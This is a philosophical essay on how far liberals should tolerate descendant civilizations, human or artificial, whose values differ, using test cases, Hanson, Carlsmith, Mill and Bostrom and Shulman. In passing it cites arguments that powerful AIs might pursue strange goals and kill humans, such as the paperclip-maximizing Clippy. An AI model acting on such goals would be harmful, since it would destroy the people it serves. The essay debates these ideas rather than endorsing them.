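# The limits of liberal toleration toward descendants who become intolerant or cause suffering

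## Toleration, self-determination and descendants with different values

Toleration means deliberately not interfering with something one objects to, although one could. Europeans urgently needed the idea during the Wars of Religion of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when Christians who thought each other's worship blasphemous had to find a way to live together. Philosophers have since applied it to sex, speech and minority customs, nearly always among people alive at the same time.

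A similar question arises between generations. A descendant civilization is any later society that grows out of ours, whether its members are biological or artificial. Its values might differ from ours as much as ours differ from those of a medieval monastery. A natural liberal response is that our descendants should choose their own values, just as we would like to choose ours. Hardly anyone who says this means it without limit, but it is hard to say where the limit lies. Perhaps respect for descendants' choices ends when they harm beings who live among them, or when they stop tolerating one another. It is also unclear what respect for free choice requires if they freely give up their ability to choose.

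### The parts of toleration

Much current work starts from an analysis by the political theorist Preston King, which the German philosopher Rainer Forst later refined. In *Toleration in Conflict* (2013), Forst divides toleration into objection, acceptance and rejection components. Andrew Jason Cohen's *Defining Toleration* gives the example of a parent who discovers that their child smokes. The parent thinks smoking is bad (the objection), but lets it go on because they want the child to grow into an adult who makes up their own mind (the acceptance). The parent still thinks the child is making a mistake, but in this setting the acceptance outweighs the objection. The rejection component covers things the parent would step in to stop, perhaps heroin, however much this limits the child's independence.

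The concept of toleration implies a limit. Forst points out that someone who tolerated everything would have to tolerate both a practice and its suppression.

Philosophers disagree about how much power the tolerator needs. King requires the power to prevent the practice. Forst requires only that nobody forces the restraint, so a small sect with no army can be tolerant if it would leave its neighbours alone even if it had one. For Cohen, the tolerator must believe that she could interfere, but the belief need not be true. None of them counts someone as tolerant if she puts up with a practice but would stop it if she could.

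The point matters for descendants because power between generations runs mostly one way. People alive now shape the schools, laws and machines that later people inherit, and later people can do little to them in return. (Whether this amounts to interfering with people who do not yet exist is a separate question.)

In *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy*, Peter Godfrey-Smith treats attempted coercion or constraint as the core of interference. Examples include harming people, threatening them or using the law against them. Civilly arguing that someone is making a mistake is not interference, though hostile speech and economic pressure fall somewhere in between. On this account, a generation can leave its descendants a library full of arguments against cruelty without interfering with them, but leaving them a constitution they can never amend would arguably be interference.

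The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration* entry calls toleration a "normatively dependent concept", meaning that the reasons to object to something, to hold back from interfering, and to refuse toleration must all come from somewhere else, such as a religion or a theory of rights. Philosophers have proposed several rival grounds, of which respect for autonomy is the best known. So the advice to be tolerant of one's descendants, taken alone, settles very little about what to tolerate.

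### What toleration is not

Many people do not care what happens in ten thousand years, and such indifference requires no tolerance. Bernard Williams, in his chapter of David Heyd's collection *Toleration* (1996), observes that if he and his neighbours announced that they were tolerating the gay couple next door, people would think them rather illiberal, because the announcement implies an objection. Williams thinks much of what passes for toleration in Europe reflects a similar indifference. After generations of religious war, some people grew sceptical of every church's claims, and others decided that God did not mind how people worshipped so long as they did it in good faith. Both groups stopped persecuting because they had come to think that less was at stake. Williams calls the result an extremely important practice of toleration, but he denies that the attitude behind it is toleration.

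Approval is not toleration either. Cohen says that one does not tolerate what one promotes, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration* entry notes that it would be odd to say someone has a high tolerance for pleasure. Likewise, a person who would be delighted by a future full of strange new values would not be tolerating them.

Defining toleration as simply restraint ignores whether the objection is justified. By that definition, a racist who leaves others alone is tolerant, and the more people he despises, the more tolerant he can be. John Horton, another contributor to Heyd's volume, concludes that toleration is not a virtue when something is too bad to tolerate, or when it is wrong to object to it at all. Someone who recoils from her descendants merely because they have six fingers or no bodies should lose her revulsion rather than just restrain it.

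Philosophers disagree about how serious an objection must be for restraint to count as toleration. Peter Nicholson, whom Horton discusses, reserves the moral ideal of toleration for cases of moral disapproval. Mary Warnock replied that this is too narrow, since she would call herself tolerant for saying nothing when her daughter's boyfriend wore sandals with a suit. Forst sides with the broader usage and admits aesthetic objections. His view seems better here, because much of what might dismay us about a distant society would strike us as empty or silly rather than wicked.

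Relativism, the view that right and wrong hold only relative to a society, does not show that we should leave our descendants alone, though people may be tempted to argue that we have no business interfering because our descendants' values will be right for them. Williams, in *Interlude: Relativism*, criticized the version of this argument that people use about foreign cultures. Its premise is that "right" can only mean "right for a given society", and its conclusion is that it is wrong for people in one society to interfere with another. But the conclusion is meant to bind everyone, whatever their society thinks, and the premise rules out any such universal rule. The argument fails for the same reason when the other society lies in the future. If "right" means "right for us", and our society approves of controlling its descendants, the relativist has no ground for complaint.

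Gordon Graham argues in Heyd's volume that Mussolini could accept that no culture has the truth and conclude that war should decide between them. But someone who believes in moral truths, he argues, may have good reason to let others express views she thinks false, because open disagreement helps people find errors, including their own. So one can be quite sure that a descendant civilization has gone wrong and still think one should leave it alone.

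### Why put up with what is wrong?

That combination is coherent but strange. Williams says that toleration seems both necessary and impossible. People need it when their convictions clash and they must either live together or fight, but that is also when they find each other's ways of life unbearable. If one group believes that the other group's elders are keeping their children from the truth, restraint looks a lot like abandoning those children. Williams writes that toleration is "required only for the intolerable". Forst states the puzzle more sharply. If a practice is wrong, he asks, how could putting up with it be right, let alone a duty?

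Williams himself answers that the two judgments have different objects. I can think your religion is thoroughly bad and see no good in its continuing, yet still see something good in your independence as the person who holds it. The goods conflict, but the judgments don't contradict each other. Williams admits, however, that the people a liberal most needs to tolerate often place little value on independence. He also doubts that the practice of toleration needs so demanding a basis, since scepticism or fear of the other side's revenge can support it too. Fear is of little use across generations, though, because the unborn have no power to retaliate.

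Heyd's introduction to the volume gives a different account of how a tolerant person thinks. She turns her attention from the practice to the person engaged in it, as one can see the same drawing first as a duck and then as a rabbit. She asks whether that person chose freely or holds the belief with integrity, instead of weighing the badness of the practice against reasons for restraint. Forst objects that this disables the reasons against the practice, which ought to keep their force. Heyd says that the switch is reversible, and that for murder or hate speech one should look at the act and disregard the agent. But the tolerant person must then decide when to switch back, and it is hard to see how she could do that without some weighing.

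In *The Difficulty of Tolerance*, the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon asks whether toleration might be only a second best. Murder deserves opposition, and racial prejudice ought to disappear. If every case were like one of these, toleration would only be a way of coping with feelings we would be better off without. He thinks there are purer cases, in which people disagree permanently and still fully respect each other, but he admits that toleration is difficult even then. Scanlon is not religious, and religious toleration seems at first to be easy for him. Then he imagines his society slowly becoming one in which nearly everyone is devout and religion runs through all public discussion. He would be very unhappy about it, even if his legal rights were perfectly secure. He does not think this concern illegitimate, because everyone has a stake in what their society becomes.

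Scanlon comes closer to the worry about descendants with the example of one's own children, who are as fully members of the society as their parents but may want a different one. A parent who believes that only people with the right values may shape the common future has to apply this to the children too, if they come to reject those values. Scanlon argues for toleration on the grounds that refusing it alienates us from people who belong to the society as much as we do.

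Scanlon ties toleration to the relation between fellow citizens, and he allows a church or a political party to exclude people who reject its beliefs. Parents and children share a society for decades, but we will never share one with people born a thousand years from now, so we would need a further argument to show that we owe them what we owe our fellow citizens.

### What the respect is for

Suppose that people a few centuries from now abandon every religion that exists today, or all adopt a single new one. Someone might accept either result provided that it came about through free discussion. Accepting values because of how people chose them, whatever the values are, is called procedural endorsement. Substantive endorsement means accepting values because of what they are. For example, someone might care only whether future people are kind, not whether they became kind through argument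 or through careful conditioning in early childhood. Most people care about both how values are chosen and what they are. Toleration is needed when someone respects the way descendants reached their values but dislikes the values themselves.

Preferring fair procedures to particular outcomes is not a neutral position. Liberals stress the difference between a state that suppresses a traditional faith and a state under which the faith merely dies out. Williams grants that the difference is real, but a believer cares mainly that the faith is gone. Someone who cares above all that descendants keep a certain religion, or a certain kind of compassion, may take little comfort in knowing that they lost it by a fair process.

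"Let them choose" is also ambiguous, because "they" could be individual descendants or the group they belong to. Autonomy is a person's capacity and opportunity to form, question and revise their own aims. Self-determination is a group's authority to settle its own values and institutions. Will Kymlicka, in Heyd's volume, shows how the two can conflict, using the Ottoman Empire's millet system, which let religious communities largely govern themselves. A group protected from outside interference can treat its own dissenters as it likes. Williams finds the same conflict in education. If fundamentalist parents are free to raise their children strictly within the faith, the children have less freedom to decide what to believe. Moshe Halbertal, replying to Kymlicka, defends communities that do not teach their children to be choosers at all. He gives Orthodox Jewish and kibbutz schooling as examples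 and sees nothing in them that would justify public interference. So even defenders of toleration disagree about whether respecting a group requires respecting its members' autonomy.

Finally, some beings have no say in anything but are still moral patients, meaning that their interests or suffering matter morally for their own sake. A newborn baby is a moral patient, though it has no aims to revise, and most people would say a dog is too. A descendant civilization could give every citizen a vote and still contain a great many moral patients who are not citizens.

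### Four test cases

Any actual civilization would be a mixture, but the following four are artificially pure so that someone who objects to one can tell what they are objecting to.

The harmless civilization spends its time reciting the digits of pi. Its members are healthy and good to each other, and anyone who would rather do something else, such as gardening, is free to do so. But they have let science and literature lapse, and nearly everything they care about seems to us a waste of a life. Because no one is harmed or coerced, the case isolates disagreement about what is worth doing. It might not call for toleration in Nicholson's narrow sense, unless wasting a life in this way is a moral failing.

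In the cruel civilization, the citizens argue freely, vote in fair elections and treat one another well. They also manufacture minds to work for them, and the work makes those minds suffer. The suffering is real and the citizens know it, so the workers are clearly moral patients. Because the citizens make decisions fairly among themselves, the remaining objection is that they harm the workers, who have no vote and no other part in the choice.

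The intolerant civilization creates nobody in order to make them suffer, and most of its people sincerely believe its official doctrine. Those who argue against the doctrine in public lose their posts and their right to publish, and if they persist they live under guard in comfortable rooms. These penalties are harms too, but the example uses mild ones because torture would make it another case about cruelty. The case isolates the suppression of dissent, since the majority determines the civilization's values by denying some of its members the opportunity to question those values.

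The abdicating civilization debates for years, with good information and no intimidation, and then votes by an enormous majority to hand all future decisions to a competent, mild authority that nobody can remove. The result is a lock-in, meaning that values or institutions can no longer be changed from within. The case isolates a conflict within self-determination, because the group exercises its authority by giving it up. Those who voted against the transfer never agreed to it. A unanimous vote would remove that complaint, but people born afterwards would still live under a decision they had no part in and cannot undo.

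## The case for tolerating descendants whose values differ from ours

The harmless civilization, whose members spend their days reciting the digits of pi, is the easiest of the four test cases to leave alone, but it is harder to say why we should. Scanlon's argument does not cover the pi-reciters, because they will never share a society with us. The American philosopher Martin Golding doubted that we owe such people anything. In *Obligations to Future Generations* (1972), he argued that obligations hold within a moral community, and that remote people belong to ours only if they share our social ideal, meaning roughly our idea of a good human life. We know too little about the distant future to assume that they will. If Golding is right, we owe the least to descendants who do not share our ideal, although they are the ones who most need our toleration.

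Defenders of toleration therefore need an argument that does not assume a shared ideal. One possible argument is based on what we would have to sacrifice to stop descendants' values from changing. A second is based on the difference between harming others and wasting what is one's own, and a third on how useful freedom is to people whose aims we cannot foresee.

### The price of stopping change

The economist Robin Hanson sketched the argument from cost in a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a book chapter in which Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon warned that advanced AI might destroy what humans value. He quoted a passage from the chapter and put "descendants" wherever it mentioned AI. The passage still made sense, and Hanson concluded that the worry has little to do with machines. Older people have long faced younger, more powerful people who care about different things. With some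 detail from his later post *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human values have always changed over time, and they have changed faster when technology and the economy changed faster.
2. Hanson expects technological and economic change to speed up more than fiftyfold within a century or so. Even without AI, people may then live alongside descendants who are stronger than they are and whose values they dislike.
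3. Preventing this would take detailed control over everything that shapes values, and over everyone who might create descendants with the wrong ones.
4. Control on that scale is more worrying than the change.

Hanson calls people who would attempt such control "value totalitarians". Political totalitarians supervise institutions in detail to stop unwanted political change, and they will give up economic growth to do it. Value totalitarians would do the same to stop unwanted changes in values. With AI, either every team building it would have to agree to give it good values, or the first team to succeed would have to stop all the others. Hanson doubts that anyone could manage this, and he distrusts the concentration of power that even an attempt would need. He says that parents teach their children values, but we recoil from the thought of a child so committed to certain teachings that she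 can no longer question them.

He does not press the last step very hard, and he ends by admitting that value totalitarianism "deserves to be among the range of responses considered" when generations come into conflict. His argument rests on comparing the harm of controlling descendants' values with the harm of letting them change, so a sufficiently terrible change could justify a great deal of control.

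Readers who discussed the comment online thought Hanson had underestimated how terrible the change might be. Past generations disagreed about which god to worship and which enemies they could kill, but those differences look small compared with a plan to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computing hardware. Humans have also seldom had both the power and the desire to exterminate their own ancestors. One reader suggested that value totalitarianism would be much more popular if that combination had been more common.

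Hanson (2025) maintains his position in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a response to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that training a mind tells you little about what it will want once it is powerful, and that powerful AIs will therefore want strange things and kill us to get them. Hanson thinks the same reasoning would condemn any descendants who change at all, since culture and natural selection shape humans as training shapes AI. When some people objected that AI might change faster, he replied that human culture will change quickly too, and that he did not see why clock time should matter rather than how much the creatures concerned live through. This is a fair challenge to people who fear AI but not their distant human descendants, though they could answer it by worrying about both.

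Part of the dispute is over what counts as a change in values. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz recounts an exchange between Hanson and Katja Grace, who writes about AI risk. Grace enjoys broccoli and would not mind coming to like other foods instead, but she would mind losing the underlying value of eating food she enjoys. If most historical changes in values have been like a change in favorite foods, they are little evidence about deeper change. When Hanson asked what deeper change she feared, Grace suggested AIs that just want to make profit, and he answered that people already want profit.

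By Grace's distinction, the harmless civilization has mostly changed its tastes. The pi-reciters still value health, kindness and doing what they enjoy, though what they enjoy bores us. They threaten nobody, so the point about exterminating ancestors does not apply to them, and Hanson's argument is about as strong here as it can be. Preventing any descendants from ever falling in love with the digits of pi would mean supervising children's games and adults' hobbies for centuries, only to replace one idle pastime with another. But Hanson's argument does not count against lighter measures, such as leaving behind good schools and books in praise of literature. It also gives us no way to distinguish the pi-reciters from the citizens of the cruel civilization except by how much we would sacrifice to avoid each, since policing everybody's values for centuries would take much the same apparatus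 in either case.

People often add that we should be glad the ancient Greeks did not fix our values. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks our gladness is a poor test, because nearly everyone is glad that the process that produced them did not aim at someone with other values. Creatures who loved suffering would be glad too. He suggests asking whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection. If we could convince Aristotle that slavery is wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

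Hanson cannot easily use this version, because he denies that rational reflection drives most changes in values. If the Greeks would still be horrified by us after hearing all our reasons, it is hard to see why we should imitate their restraint. A similar reply in *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* is that earlier humans do not endorse the drift of values away from their own. Carlsmith concludes that anyone who cares about the future and expects drift to make it worthless has a reason to seek more control over it. He remains uncomfortable with that conclusion and thinks others should be too.

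Hanson also has a more direct reason for indulging descendants. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), an essay for Quillette, he argues that natural selection favours creatures who favour their descendants, even very different ones, and that AIs are literally our descendants because they inherit our culture. *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* extends the word to anything that inherits features from an earlier thing, such as a novel inspired by another novel. One reader objected that our instincts and traditions lead us to care about biological offspring, and that calling AIs descendants does not extend that care to them. That objection seems right. Also, even if selection favours an attitude, it does not follow that we ought to have it.

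The evolutionary argument may not support tolerating the pi-reciters in any case. Hanson thinks the descendants most worth indulging include those likely to reproduce and spread widely. In *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, Faggella introduces an interview in which he warns that humanity is losing the adaptive capacities that once made civilizations robust. A society that has let its science lapse to recite digits seems to be an example of that loss.

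### The people who like paperclips

A reason to leave the pi-reciters alone should concern how they live as well as the downsides of stopping them. Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* offers one. Clippy is a hypothetical AI from debates about AI risk whose only goal is to make paperclips, and it kills everybody to use their atoms. People object that Clippy murders and steals, and that it fills the universe with something worthless, but they seldom separate the two objections. Carlsmith invents a case where only the second applies.

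Carlsmith imagines a liberal society much like ours, but with a sect that arose in the 1960s and has been growing since. Its members are kind, cooperative and meticulous about the law, but they mainly want to use their own resources to make paperclips. They keep neat stacks of boxes in their backyards and garages, and the richer members own whole warehouses. Carlsmith doubts that a liberal should see any problem here. A liberal also leaves alone the other people on the same street, who include a woman who listens to noise music, a man who watches bad television in a drunken haze, a stamp collector and a Mormon.

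A wish to stop the paperclip people would be what he calls a meddling preference. He divides the world into spheres, such as bodies and property, that properly belong to different people. Some norms protect the borders between spheres, for example by forbidding theft and requiring consent. A meddling preference concerns what somebody else does inside her own sphere. Theories about what makes the world good tend to produce such preferences, because they apply to what happens everywhere. A utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, will notice that the man in front of the television would get more pleasure from Mozart.

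This distinguishes the harmless civilization from the cruel one, which the argument from cost could not do. Carlsmith thinks a private sphere protects pointless activity, even by a whole society, but not torture. He imagines a man who wakes up among peaceful aliens who suffer nothing, enjoy very little and use all their resources to make paperclips. Although the man prefers fun to paperclips, Carlsmith finds it very plausible that he should mostly leave them alone. He might escape to another planet, but he should not take over their government and refit their factories. The pi-reciters have a better claim to be left alone than these aliens, since they are healthy and good to each other. We can still object to how they spend their lives, so leaving them alone is toleration in Cohen's full sense.

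In the second, harder stage of the story, the paperclip people are smarter, more productive and better coordinated than everyone else. Their work makes the whole society richer and healthier, and every deal they strike is informed, voluntary and good for both sides. Their population, share of capital and political influence all grow. Analysts predict that in a few decades they will be more powerful than all the other groups combined, at a time when this will give them enormous influence over humanity's future. Carlsmith stipulates that we know for certain they will keep respecting everyone's rights. The paperclip piles will hide no suffering or slavery, and other people will keep secure backyards that are huge by today's standards, but most of the future's resources will still become paperclips.

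Carlsmith calls this "a catastrophic waste of potential", with some twenty billion reachable galaxies in mind. But he thinks it is a different sort of loss from murder, more like losing a race to settle uninhabited land. We may defend ourselves against people who break the basic norms and, while those norms are secure, compete with people who want different things. We become the aggressors if we use force merely because we would put the galaxies to better use.

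One objection is that disputes over land are serious. Carlsmith half-jokingly describes this one as being over who gets the bigger backyard, but takes the joke back in a note, where he writes that many human and animal lineages have suffered and died out for lack of land, and that most wars are about land. In his story everyone else still has an ample backyard, but real competitors might not leave them one. Carlsmith concedes that every conscious being could lose its possessions or die even if everyone respected property and obeyed the law. So whether the second stage is harmless depends on how much everyone else has left, and respect for borders does not guarantee that they have enough. The problem is worse with beings who can copy themselves, since they could multiply claims to resources much faster than any human sect.

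Some liberals expect ordinary institutions to deal with concentrated wealth. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that markets under democratic government are the best way to run even a civilization spread across many planets. They point out that Rockefeller's huge head start in oil and Carnegie's in steel did not give their companies lasting control of world markets. Trade moves resources to the users who value them most, and democracies can break up companies that grow too strong. But markets measure value by what people will pay, and Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that economists' proofs of market efficiency concern the satisfaction of preferences, which does not always bring pleasure. If the richest buyers are descendants who want paperclips above all, an efficient market will give them the galaxies. Breaking up companies would not help much if those buyers were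 millions of separate households.

Peaceful competition might even favour such people systematically. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), Carlsmith looks for ways good values could be at an inherent disadvantage. A society that spends resources on beauty or on preventing suffering has less left for growth than one that wants only to grow. If that difference matters over the long run, the second stage describes a likely result of leaving everyone alone, and liberals would have to decide how much of the future they were willing to lose by lawful means.

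Another complaint is that paperclips are an unfair example. Some of Carlsmith's readers expect that real beings with strange values would make things we could partly appreciate, as people who dislike death metal can still admire the musicianship. Human paperclip enthusiasts would surely have rival sects, heroes and favourite brands, and the pi-reciters might have great performers and disputes about tempo. They would then be easier to tolerate because we would have less to object to, but this does not support tolerating a society that really had wasted everything.

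The greatest difficulty in extending the argument from neighbours to descendants is that neighbours already exist. We can respect the paperclip people's property by staying out of their backyards, but people who may never be born own nothing yet. In the essay on Hanson, Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants to maximize paperclips. Diverting it towards a button that will create Bill, who has a different morality, would not brainwash Sally. (He adds that training an AI today is less like this and raises a more serious worry about brainwashing.) The case against meddling therefore supports leaving the pi-reciters alone once they exist, but it offers much less guidance on whether we may try beforehand to have descendants who prefer gardening.

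### Freedom for people whose aims we cannot foresee

It is hard to know what to want for people in the distant future if we cannot know what they will care about. In *The Freedom of Future People* (2023), Andreas Schmidt, a philosopher at the University of Groningen, suggests that we want them to be free, because freedom is useful to people with almost any aims. This is the most direct reply to Golding, since we can leave people something useful without sharing their ideal. Schmidt calls his position long-term liberalism. It makes freedom a central goal of institutions, policies and social norms, often with particular concern for the distant future. By freedom he means having options, and a person has an option only if she is able to take it, so a lack of means reduces freedom just as a prohibition does.

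His main premise is that freedom has what the philosopher Ian Carter calls non-specific value. We want money for particular purchases, but also because we do not know what we will want next year. Options are useful in the same way. People's tastes change more than they expect, and it makes sense to look around before settling on a career or a partner. People also learn from one another's experiments in living.

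The next premise is that these reasons also apply to future people. Schmidt thinks some of them even grow stronger with time. If societies keep changing as they have over the past two centuries, later people will probably want lives very different from ours. And an experiment that requires sacrifices is more worthwhile when many generations can use the result.

Schmidt adds an argument from moral uncertainty, which would support toleration even if future people were easier to predict. Thoughtful people disagree about ethics, so we should not be certain of our own views, and we should prefer actions that look acceptable from many moral standpoints. A fundamentalist Christian theocracy has some small chance of being the best political system, but on many credible views it is morally far worse than liberal democracy, so it is the riskier choice. We should also prefer actions that later people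 can reverse, because they will probably know more than we do, especially about their own circumstances. Schmidt does not expect a period of repression to produce freedom later, because institutions tend to persist and past promises of a short dictatorship followed by a free society have not turned out well. If he is right, a value totalitarian who planned to relax her control once everyone had good values would probably never do it.

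These arguments don't all support the same conclusion about the harmless civilization. We might be wrong that reciting pi wastes a life, and even a little doubt makes force unattractive when nobody is getting hurt. But the pi-reciters have let science and literature lapse. A young woman there who wanted to be a physicist would find nobody to teach her, so in Schmidt's sense she is not free to become one, even though no law forbids it. A long-term liberal would like the old textbooks to survive somewhere she could find them.

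Moral uncertainty can also be a reason not to share resources with people whose values we distrust. Wei Dai, one of Carlsmith's readers, used this argument against giving AIs with different values a large stake in the future. He worried that our descendants might learn which moral theory is right after millions of years of study, only to find that others control most of the universe. He thought it would be better to keep the resources and hand them over later if that proved right. Carlsmith replied that a small team of programmers could use the same argument to keep power from the rest of humanity, promising to share it once they had worked out what was best.

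The reply shows that keeping options open does not justify one group taking charge of everything, but the worry about using up irrecoverable resources remains. Descendants who recite digits of pi on a single planet leave nearly all the future's options intact, so moral uncertainty supports leaving them alone. If they were about to convert every reachable galaxy into machines for computing more digits, moral uncertainty would give others a serious reason to ask them to wait.

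Some descendants may not want options at all. Schmidt considers a related objection, the "paradox of choice", the claim that too much choice makes people worse off. He answers that the experiments behind it are weak, often fail to replicate and show little about whole lives or societies. That answer may be enough for humans, but not for beings whose desires never change and who have known since childhood exactly what they like. Two of the best reasons for having options are that our tastes may change and that we may need to explore to find out what we like, and neither applies to them.

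There are other, weaker reasons to keep options available to our descendants. We do not know whether they will be content with fewer options, and a person who dislikes options can usually ignore them. Children born later may differ from their parents, and circumstances may change even if desires do not. For example, a people who had forgotten all astronomy would do badly if a comet were approaching. These reasons do not show that contented people are missing anything.

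Schmidt's view could even count against toleration here. He distinguishes promoting freedom, which means bringing about more of it, from respecting freedom, which means not interfering with people who set their own ends. To judge what we should promote, he adds up everyone's freedom, giving extra weight to those who have little. By that measure, a society with few options is a worse outcome even if its members are content, and we have some reason to steer history away from it. He also wants his view to capture part of a duty, defended by Andreas Bengtson, not to treat future generations paternalistically. It is hard to promote people's freedom without paternalism when they would rather have fewer options. By Godfrey-Smith's standard, sending the pi-reciters a physics teacher would not count as interference if they could turn her away. Compulsory lessons would give them more options but show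 them less respect.

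## Harm to beings inside a descendant civilization

Carlsmith's story of a man who wakes up among paperclip-making aliens is a variation on one that Eliezer Yudkowsky told the podcaster Lex Fridman, in which the aliens have something like factory farming. Carlsmith points out that when Yudkowsky wants a listener to feel like taking over the alien world, he mentions war and suffering and leaves out dull uses of resources. (Yudkowsky does the same in his short story "Three Worlds Collide", where humans meet a species that eats its own conscious children.) Most people would probably react as Yudkowsky expects, leaving the pi-reciters alone but not the cruel civilization, whose citizens manufacture minds that suffer at their work. Liberals have a standard explanation of the difference.

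### The harm principle

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people may use power against someone's will only to prevent harm to others. Under this harm principle, we may argue or plead with a man who is wasting his life, but we may not force him to stop for his own good. The principle therefore protects the pi-reciters but not the citizens of the cruel civilization, who harm others.

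"Harm" needs a definition, since almost anything a person does makes somebody a little worse off. The most influential one comes from the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who explains in *Harm to Self* (1986) that an act harms someone in the relevant sense only if it sets back her interests and wrongs her by violating her rights. Both parts are necessary. Cohen (2018), in *Harm*, repeats Feinberg's example of a person so frail that a sneeze could knock him over. The fall would set back his interests, but the sneezer would not have wronged him. Pain is not the same as harm either, since a hard workout hurts but gives the police no reason to stop it. The treatment of the workers in the cruel civilization meets both conditions, because the workers have an obvious interest in not suffering and the citizens make them suffer for the citizens' own benefit.

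Feinberg's account also shows why our horror is not the reason to object. He discusses people who are outraged merely by knowing what their neighbours might be doing behind drawn blinds. They may be right that the conduct is wrong, but it does not wrong them, and Feinberg concludes that a liberal cannot use their outrage as grounds for punishing harmless acts. People who shudder at what their descendants may do in ten thousand years are in the same position. If our distress were what counted, we might have to object to the pi-reciters as much as to the citizens of the cruel civilization.

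Holtug (2002) observes in *The harm principle* that if every bad effect counts as a harm, the principle will hardly protect anyone's liberty. He examines narrower conceptions, including ones that build morality into the definition as Feinberg's does, and concludes that none of them yields a plausible principle. One difficulty with Feinberg's version is that we need to know which acts wrong people before we can apply it. The cruel citizens could accept the harm principle as written and still deny that they harm anyone, because they believe nobody can wrong a worker.

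Cohen answers a similar complaint from John Horton. He grants that no type of act is always harmful, since even a killing may be self-defence. But he argues that some individual cases are clear, and that we can reason from them to the unclear ones. This is a good answer to someone who wants to use the principle, though it would not persuade the citizens.

Mill also excluded children and what he called "backward states of society" from his principle, and he thought despotism legitimate in such societies if it improved people. Few liberals would defend that second exclusion now. It would let an earlier generation call any values it disliked backward and then do as it pleased with its descendants. The case against the cruel civilization does not need this exclusion, because the citizens are competent adults who are harming others.

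### Victims without a say

The citizens have a reply. They are a self-governing people who debated the matter honestly and voted. If self-determination means anything, they may say, it means that outsiders don't get to overrule the result. The main argument against them runs as follows:

1. Self-determination gives a group authority over those who share in its choices.
2. The workers had no say, so they do not share in the choice that makes them suffer.
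3. Therefore the citizens' choice cannot license what they do to the workers.

Mill wrote that even in democracies described as self-governing, the people who exercise power are not always the people subject to it.

The first premise is too simple, because groups have legitimate authority over many people who had no say in their decisions. A tourist cannot vote, but she must drive on the same side of the road as everyone else, a rule that protects her too. The locals may not send her down a mine for their own profit, even if they voted to do so. A better premise would be that a vote can justify sacrifices, if at all, only from those who took part in it. To impose something on anyone else, the group needs a reason that takes account of that person's interests.

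Giving the workers a vote would not always protect them. If every worker could vote but there were ten citizens for each worker, the practice could win by ten to one, and the workers would suffer exactly as before. Mill called this kind of outcome the tyranny of the majority, and he thought that people need protection from it as much as from any other abuse of power. So the lack of a vote is not the worst thing about the workers' position. Their suffering and their use as mere equipment are worse, and the lack of a vote only takes away the citizens' best excuse for them.

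The citizens might object to the second premise that they considered the workers' interests when they voted, so the workers had a say through them. But Mill thought that wherever one class is dominant, much of the country's morality comes from that class's interests and feelings of superiority, as it did between Spartans and Helots or between planters and the people they enslaved. The citizens live off the workers' labour, so they are especially poor representatives of the workers' interests.

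The conclusion does not settle what anyone should do. Cohen holds that harm is necessary but not sufficient to justify interference, and Mill warned that attempts at control can do more damage than they prevent. Whether earlier people could ever justify using force is a further question.

The case of descendants who merely stand by is also less clear, such as a civilization that makes no suffering workers itself but ignores its neighbours' workers. Mill thought that society could sometimes hold people responsible for failing to protect the defenceless, and Feinberg defends laws that require easy rescues. Cohen disagrees in an interview with Aaron Ross Powell, *A Tolerant Society Can't Mitigate Every Felt Harm*. He says that someone who lets a child drown to save his shoes does wrong, but has not done anything to the child, and the state may not force him to help. By that standard we would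 have to tolerate the bystanders, although we could still criticise them.

### Adults who consent

Mill protected acts that affect other people as long as those people give "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". A boxer will get hurt, but he has agreed to it, and Cohen would not let anyone interfere. So if the citizens did the painful work themselves, and each of them freely took a turn, their civilization would be strange but no longer cruel, though we might still think them foolish.

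Citizens who manufacture their workers could also design them to consent. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, which considers how humans might live alongside minds that run on computers, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that an AI capable of informed consent should not have to work without giving it. But they do not think consent reliably protects such minds, even ones as intelligent as a human adult, because designers could build a worker who agrees to everything. Citizens could also select for consent. Suppose a thousand different workers hear an honest description of a miserable job, and 999 refuse. The citizens could make a billion copies of the one who accepts, and they would then have a billion willing workers without having lied to or threatened any of them.

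Consent can still count when somebody has shaped it, because everyone's preferences come from somewhere. Bostrom and Shulman do not think it generally wrong to design an AI with particular motivations. A worker who loves sorting screws and feels fine doing it has little to complain about. They say designers should aim for minds that would approve of having been created, but should try not to create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve.

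This rule restricts the designers before the worker exists, when she has no liberty to restrict, so it doesn't yet conflict with Mill's. The conflict arises once she exists and asks to carry on, because stopping her would override an adult's own judgment about her life. If she understands the alternatives and still prefers her painful job, a liberal would find it hard to take it away from her, though he could forbid the citizens to make another worker like her.

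### Children and animals

Children don't share in a group's choices, yet every society has to make decisions for them. Mill complained that people treat a man's children as if they were part of him, and resent any law that comes between him and them. He thought the state should protect children and make sure they got an education.

Authority over children is easiest to defend when adults use it for the children's benefit. Babies object to vaccination because it hurts, but it is good for them. Suppose a descendant civilization puts every ten-year-old through a week of agony as a rite of passage. By this test, the adults would have to show that the rite makes the children better off, and their own love of the ceremony would not be enough.

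They might sincerely think they had shown it. Powell describes a court case about children who handed out religious literature by the roadside. If their parents were right that the children would otherwise burn in hell for eternity, he says, it would be monstrous to stop them for the sake of an afternoon at school. He concludes that the court's decision makes sense only if the parents' belief is false. Likewise, anyone who objects to a rite of passage that supposedly saves children from hell has to take a view on whether that belief is true. We therefore can't apply the harm principle and stay neutral about religion when a mistake would harm someone else.

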